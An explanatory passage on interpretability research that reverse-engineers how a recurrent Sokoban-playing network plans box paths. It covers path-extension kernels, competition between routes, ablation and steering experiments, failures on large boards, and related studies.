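| **1** | agent | | wall | wall |
| **2** | | box ↓ | wall | wall |
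| **3** | | ↓ | wall | wall |
| **4** | | → | → | target |

The agent starts building the path from both ends. Kernels that process the screen detect the box and the target by their colours. They activate the "down" channel at B2, where the box is, and the "right" channel at C4, where one push would move the box onto the target.

Plan-extension kernels then lengthen both pieces. A box pushed down from B2 arrives at B3, so the forward kernel of the "down" channel copies activation one square down, from B2 to B3. The backward kernel of the "right" channel copies activation one square left, from C4 to B4. The pieces now meet, because a push down from B3 takes the box to B4. Because the network starts from both ends, it completes this path in one round of extension instead of the three it would need if it started only from the box.

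Further kernels connect different directions, which allows a path to turn. If R and D are the activations of the "right" and "down" channels, with rows r numbered from the top and columns c from the left, a simplified formula for the input to the "right" channel is

input(r, c) = a·R(r, c−1) + b·R(r, c+1) + t·D(r−1, c) + u·D(r, c+1) + k·R(r, c) − w·D(r, c) + s(r, c)

All the constants are positive. The a and b terms extend a straight path forwards and backwards, and the t and u terms extend a path round a corner. The network's weights for straight extension are larger than those for turns, so a path normally turns only when it can't continue straight. The last term, s, contains signals from the board that are positive near boxes and targets and negative where a path has to stop. The real network feeds similar sums, with more channels and terms than the formula shows, into the gates i, j,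 f and o.

The weights in these kernels encode where a box ends up after a push in each direction, which amounts to part of a model of the game's rules. The network learned this without being given such a model.

#### Abandoning a path

The same kernels can also remove a path. At a wall, s makes the activation negative, and the terms with a and b pass the negative value to the neighbouring squares. The path therefore disappears square by square, starting at the dead end, until an alternative path from an earlier fork becomes stronger.

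Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the network built a plan on a 20×20 level. The path growing backwards from the target first ran into a wall. Negative activations then spread back along the path to a fork, where the path took another direction and joined the piece growing from the box. When the researchers forced the activations near the wall to be positive, the network produced a plan that went through the wall.

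They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. Making the negative square positive prevented the weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels, but in only 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. A likely reason for the lower figure is that negative values in short-term channels are also used to choose between competing directions.

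#### Choosing between routes

The terms with k and w produce this choice. Each short-term channel strengthens its own activation at a square and weakens those of the other directions, so a direction with a small initial advantage soon dominates. In a level with two equally good routes, the network normally settled on one within two steps. After the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes remained active.

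#### From the plan to a button press

The network turns the boxes' paths into moves for the agent. To push a box down, the agent has to stand above it, so one agent channel copies a box channel's "down" activations one square higher. The agent channels also extend their own paths from the agent to the box. Four further channels extract the move at the agent's current square, and another four spread it over the whole board, where the dense layers use it. After each move, kernels detect the new positions of the agent and the boxes and delete the part of the plan already carried out.

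### Testing the account

If the path channels store the plan, the agent should play much worse without their contents. The researchers set the stored values of the 59 path channels to zero and let the network recompute them from the current screen. On medium levels, this reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent. If the original rate is 76.6 per cent, the agent would still solve about 32 per cent of these levels. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced the solve rate by only 10.5 per cent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

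The experiment measures how much the agent depends on the information a channel carries over from earlier steps, not how much it depends on the channel itself. The agent needs the next-action channels for every move, but the network can recompute their contents each time.

A second test used 10,000 situations from play. The researchers edited the channels according to their labels and counted how often they could make the agent switch to an action they had chosen. The table includes the results for probes from the 2024 study.

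| What the researchers edited | Successful interventions |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Agent probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are the least surprising, because those channels are only a step or two from the output. The box channels beat the box probe by little more than the margin of error, while the agent channels did much better than the agent probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes did worse because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The agent channels still scored low, partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included situations in which it was.

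The probes' scores are best-case figures because a trial counted as a success if any of the alternative directions worked. Averaged over all the directions tried, the box probe succeeded 49.3 per cent of the time and the agent probe 7.1 per cent.

#### A race between two routes

The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes. According to the reading of the weights, it can do this without comparing their lengths. A path grows by about one square per convolution, so the shorter route normally connects first and then suppresses the other. If this is right, the agent should take a longer route when that route gets a head start.

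To test this, the researchers built a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and wrote both into the network's memory, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which arrived with a stronger activation. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. This was only one level, but the prediction was specific, and someone who had only watched the agent play would probably have expected the opposite.

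It also helps explain why Taufeeque and colleagues found no representation of each plan's value when they looked for one in 2024. From this, they concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search by comparing complete plans. In the later account, routes do compete, but through activations at individual squares, so no single number has to represent the value of a whole route.

The 2025 study describes the agent as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Whether the label fits depends on how strictly one defines it. The agent constructs alternative routes and chooses between them, but it mostly chooses whichever one connects first.

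#### Larger boards

Convolutions work on a grid of any size, but the network's final dense layers accept only 10×10 boards. For larger boards, the researchers replaced the dense layers with a small probe that predicts the next action from the last recurrent layer and matches the original network's action 77.9 per cent of the time. This version solved a simple zigzag level at sizes up to 15×15 but failed at 16×16. It also failed on 30×30 and 40×40 versions of the level with the dead end.

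In the channels, activations weakened as a path grew longer, so the two ends never met. The researchers therefore multiplied the kernels that carry plans from one step to the next by a constant. With a factor of 1.2, the network solved the zigzag level at sizes up to 25×25 and the other level up to 40×40.

A rough calculation shows why the factor matters. If each extension preserves 85 per cent of the activation, only 4 per cent remains after 20 squares (0.85^20). A factor of 1.2 raises 0.85 to 1.02, so the activation no longer fades. A factor of 1.4 raises it to 1.19, and 20 extensions would multiply the activation by about 32 if nothing limited it. The paper is inconsistent about which factor works. In the main text, the network solves the 40×40 level with a factor of 1.4, but in the appendix it does so with 1.2, while with 1.4 it gets stuck in a loop and has chaotic activations elsewhere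 on the board.

The repair supports the explanation that long paths fade, but it is weaker evidence about the individual kernels because the researchers scaled all the kernels that carry the hidden state into the cell state, including many that have nothing to do with extending paths. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well, though the account might suggest the opposite. The researchers also demonstrated the repair on only a few hand-made designs and reported no success rate for large levels in general.

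### Why this agent was readable

The main reason is that the hidden state keeps the board's layout. To find the network's plan for a square, a researcher can look at the same place in each channel, after correcting for the small shifts. What happens to a square in one move also depends only on nearby squares, so 3×3 kernels can express Sokoban's rules.

The input is also close to symbolic. Each square of the board is a single pixel whose colour shows what is there, so the network needs no detectors for edges or shapes. Guez and colleagues had used 8×8 pixels per square.

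The first two layers, which encode the screen, do not replace negative numbers with zero. Three linear operations in a row are equivalent to one, so the researchers could combine the kernels of both encoding layers with those of a gate into a single 9×9 kernel from the screen to that gate. Pictures of these combined kernels show which colours at which positions activate a path channel.

Some of these advantages also help the agent play. Guez and colleagues found that a DRC solved 99 per cent of test levels after a billion training steps, compared with 74 per cent for a network of the same depth whose LSTM layers had no spatial layout. A design that suits a game may therefore sometimes make the agent more interpretable without making it play worse, at least when the game takes place on a small grid.

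### What the account leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering. Besides the 21 unlabelled channels, they list two kinds of behaviour they can't explain. The agent sometimes moves one box part of the way, works on another and returns to the first, and they don't know what makes it switch. Its choice of route can also change when the researchers move the agent by one square or slightly alter an obstacle, even when the change doesn't affect which route is best.

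The kernels also fit the algorithm imperfectly. The clear pattern of forward and backward extension appears when the researchers average over many kernels. Most of the individual kernels in one set shown in the paper don't match the ideal pattern, though many of these are shifted versions of it or contain an extra square or two.

A stronger test would replace the learned kernels with hand-made ones that follow the description, as researchers did for InceptionV1's curve detectors, and measure how many levels the agent still solves. The study reports no such test, which would show how much of the agent's skill the description captures. The existing experiments mostly test one mechanism at a time.

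#### Other networks

The main structural findings held in other training runs. The researchers trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different random starting weights and labelled their channels automatically, by how well each predicted future moves. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed clear competition between directions. On the original network, the automatic labels agreed only moderately with the manual ones, with an F1 score of 73.7 per cent for box and agent channels. The researchers don't report repeating the interventions on the new networks. Bush and colleagues had also used probes to infer a search from both ends in a separately trained DRC.

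For other designs, the evidence comes from probes. The 2024 study found that probes can also predict where boxes will go from a ResNet's activations, with an F1 score of 84.5 per cent. But a ResNet has no memory, so it computes its plan from scratch at every step, and more steps don't improve the plan. It may use a quite different algorithm to reach similar predictions.

In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent Sokoban agents that run their layers only once per move. The plans a probe decoded were at first more complete in a four-layer agent than in a two-layer one, but the smaller agent caught up over the next few moves and played almost equally well. This is consistent with a plan that grows a little with every pass through the layers. The study doesn't examine whether these agents' kernels resemble those of the DRC.

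Researchers have also used probes and interventions to study world models, networks that learn to simulate a game. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examined two models of Breakout and Pong with very different designs. Linear probes could read object positions and scores from both, and shifting the activations along the probes' directions changed the simulated game accordingly. This shows that the models use this information, but not what rules they follow to update it.

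Automation may eventually make weight reading less laborious, though the evidence so far is stronger for probing. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and the question that Bush and colleagues had studied, but not their findings. The AI agents recovered an average of 8.33 of 11 findings. Their underlying language models might have seen the original paper in training, but other systems built on the same or similar models recovered at most about a fifth of the findings, so memory alone is unlikely to explain the result. The AI agents were good at finding quantities to probe for but weaker at interventions and mechanisms, and they failed to discover that the network plans from both ends.
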